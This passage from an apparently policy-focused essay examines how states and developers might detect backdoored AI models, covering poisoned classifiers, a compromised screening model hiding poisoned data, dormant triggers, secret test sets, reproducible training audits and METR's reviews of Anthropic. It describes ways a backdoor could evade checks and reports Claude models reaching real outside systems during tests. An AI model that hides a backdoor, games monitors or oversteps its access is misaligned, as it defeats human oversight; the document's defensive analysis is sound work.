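Many of the defences are models too. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for poisoned conversations. If that model had been compromised, it could have given the poisoned ones a low rating. Developers also use classifiers, models that screen another model's conversations for dangerous content. Bowers and colleagues (2026) found that 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier, with so little loss of ordinary performance that testers might not notice.

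Thompson's trick would be harder for a model than for a compiler. A compiler inserts an exact copy of its additions, but a model would have to pass on its loyalty by influencing training, which might weaken or distort it, as happened with the students of the cat-hating teacher. However, a capable model could adapt its method to the defences it met.

#### Applying Wheeler's method

Wheeler's comparison is hard to apply to models. The closest thing to source code is the training program, the data and the random numbers, and nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents. Even when all of these are the same, two untampered training runs on different chips or software can produce different weights because tiny rounding differences build up, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. The developer could compare the two models' behavior instead, but the tests could again miss a rare trigger.

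It may be more practical to compare the tools' results. Suppose a developer has to clean 10 million training examples and suspects the model that filters them. The developer could have an unrelated company's model filter the same examples. If the two models disagreed on one example in a thousand, people would have 10,000 to read, which is a few weeks' work for a small team. Those 10,000 would include any poisoned example that only one model had let through.

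But the other model may not be independent enough. AI companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so the same 250 planted documents could have compromised both filters. One model may also have been trained on the other's output. A state that used this method would have to know where both models' data came from, and should probably have people write the most important tools, such as the program that compares hashes.

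### What would count as success

#### No further losses

A recovery can seem to have succeeded because things stop going wrong, when a remaining spy has only paused. Hanssen stopped spying for more than four years after 1981, and for more than seven after 1991 apart from one failed approach to Russian military intelligence. During the second pause, the FBI arrested Ames and then saw several quiet years.

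The formula for a mole hunt that finds nobody also works for a quiet period after an arrest. In this case, d is the chance that a remaining spy would have caused a noticeable loss in that time, assuming nothing else would have caused one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a second spy remains, and an active spy causes a noticeable loss in 60% of years. Three quiet years then reduce the chance that he remains to about 3%. But if there is an even chance that a remaining spy has stopped work until the danger passes, d can't rise above 50%. The chance that he remains is then about 19% after three quiet years, and it never falls below about 18%.

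For the border police's drones, d may be close to zero. A smuggler who hears that the police have found the painted roofs will stop using them, and an attacker with a second pattern may be saving it for one important night.

METR (2026) drew some of its confidence in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from weeks of public use without major incidents. Such a record is reasonable evidence against an accidental fault that might appear in any conversation, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor that only an attacker can set off.

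A search that finds nothing can also be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set that should have been included. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts in August while collecting files for METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

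It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search is much more convincing than the first, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude. The missing incident was found because an outsider needed the files.

#### Triggers the repair team hasn't seen

Engineers who know what is in a test can pass it without removing the problem. Suppose the border police have found 40 roof patterns that the drones ignore. The police could give 20 to the supplier's engineers and keep the other 20 secret for the test. If the repaired model still ignored the secret patterns, the engineers would have trained it to recognize only the 20 they were given and left the backdoor in place.

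If the repaired model reports every vehicle with a secret pattern, the police can put a limit on the remaining risk:

highest plausible share of patterns that still work = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of secret patterns tested. With 20, the police could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the attacker's patterns still worked. With 300, the limit would be about 1%. This assumes that the secret patterns are a random sample of those the attacker might use, and it doesn't cover a second backdoor with a different kind of trigger. The model might also still detect the patterns internally, as Huang and colleagues found in an agent they had treated.

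The police could test the repair team as well as the repaired model. Another team would plant backdoors in some copies of a clean model, without telling the repair team which copies or what the triggers were. If the repair team removed 18 of 20 backdoors, the police would have a rough estimate of its success rate, although a foreign service might hide its backdoors better. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models, which could supply similar evidence. This kind of test is much harder with people because, although a police force can offer its officers staged bribes, a security service can't create a real traitor to see whether its mole hunters catch him.

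The secret tests should include unlawful orders as well as triggers, in case the repair has weakened the model's ability to refuse them.

#### A training record that others can repeat

A developer could also let outsiders repeat parts of the training. It would divide the training into, say, 1,000 stretches, save a checkpoint after each one, and give an auditor the checkpoint's hash when it is saved. Later the auditor would pick some stretches at random, run them again from the recorded checkpoints and data, and compare the results with the checkpoints the developer saved.

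If someone had tampered with 10 of the 1,000 stretches, an auditor who repeated 50 stretches would have only about a 40% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat about 260, which would cost about $58 million for the $225 million training run in the previous section. Both sides would also need software and chips that gave nearly identical results. Otherwise, the auditor would have to allow for small differences, and an attacker might hide a change among them.

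This check would expose the engineer who swapped the drones' file, because the swapped file would not match the last checkpoint in the record. It would miss poisoned data, because the auditor would train on the same poisoned examples and get the same compromised model, just as Wheeler's test passes a compiler with a backdoor in its source code. Investigators could still use the record to find exactly which data to examine.

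### How far outside reviewers can get today

The best recent evidence on independent audits comes from METR's work at Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the part on misalignment, which means a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend.

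Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

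This falls short of confirming that a model is trustworthy. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe might still be disloyal, and a drone needs very little ability to ignore a painted roof. The review was also fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company removed nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a state little information about planted loyalties. Less than one of its 186 pages covers its claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is useful as a second reading but can't count as independent.

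METR has since had better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Outsiders with enough access can evidently question a company's conclusions in public.

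Outside evaluators can't always show the evidence behind their conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. When the British committee asked about these cuts, White replied in December that Anthropic could not share the material because it might help other AI developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

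Even full access might not settle the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no established methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe or because its training taught it to pass such tests.

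Banerjee and Aarne also accept that nobody may ever be certain that a model is clean, so they recommend monitoring it while it is in use and blocking harmful actions as they occur. For the border police, that could mean having officers review a random sample of raw drone video every day, including footage of vehicles that the model did not report. They would need to do this for as long as the drones flew.

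Unlike the British committee, a state can give its auditors security clearances and order a supplier to show them everything. The public would still have to take much of the result on trust. The inspector general's full report on Hanssen, for example, is 674 pages long, but the public version is 31.
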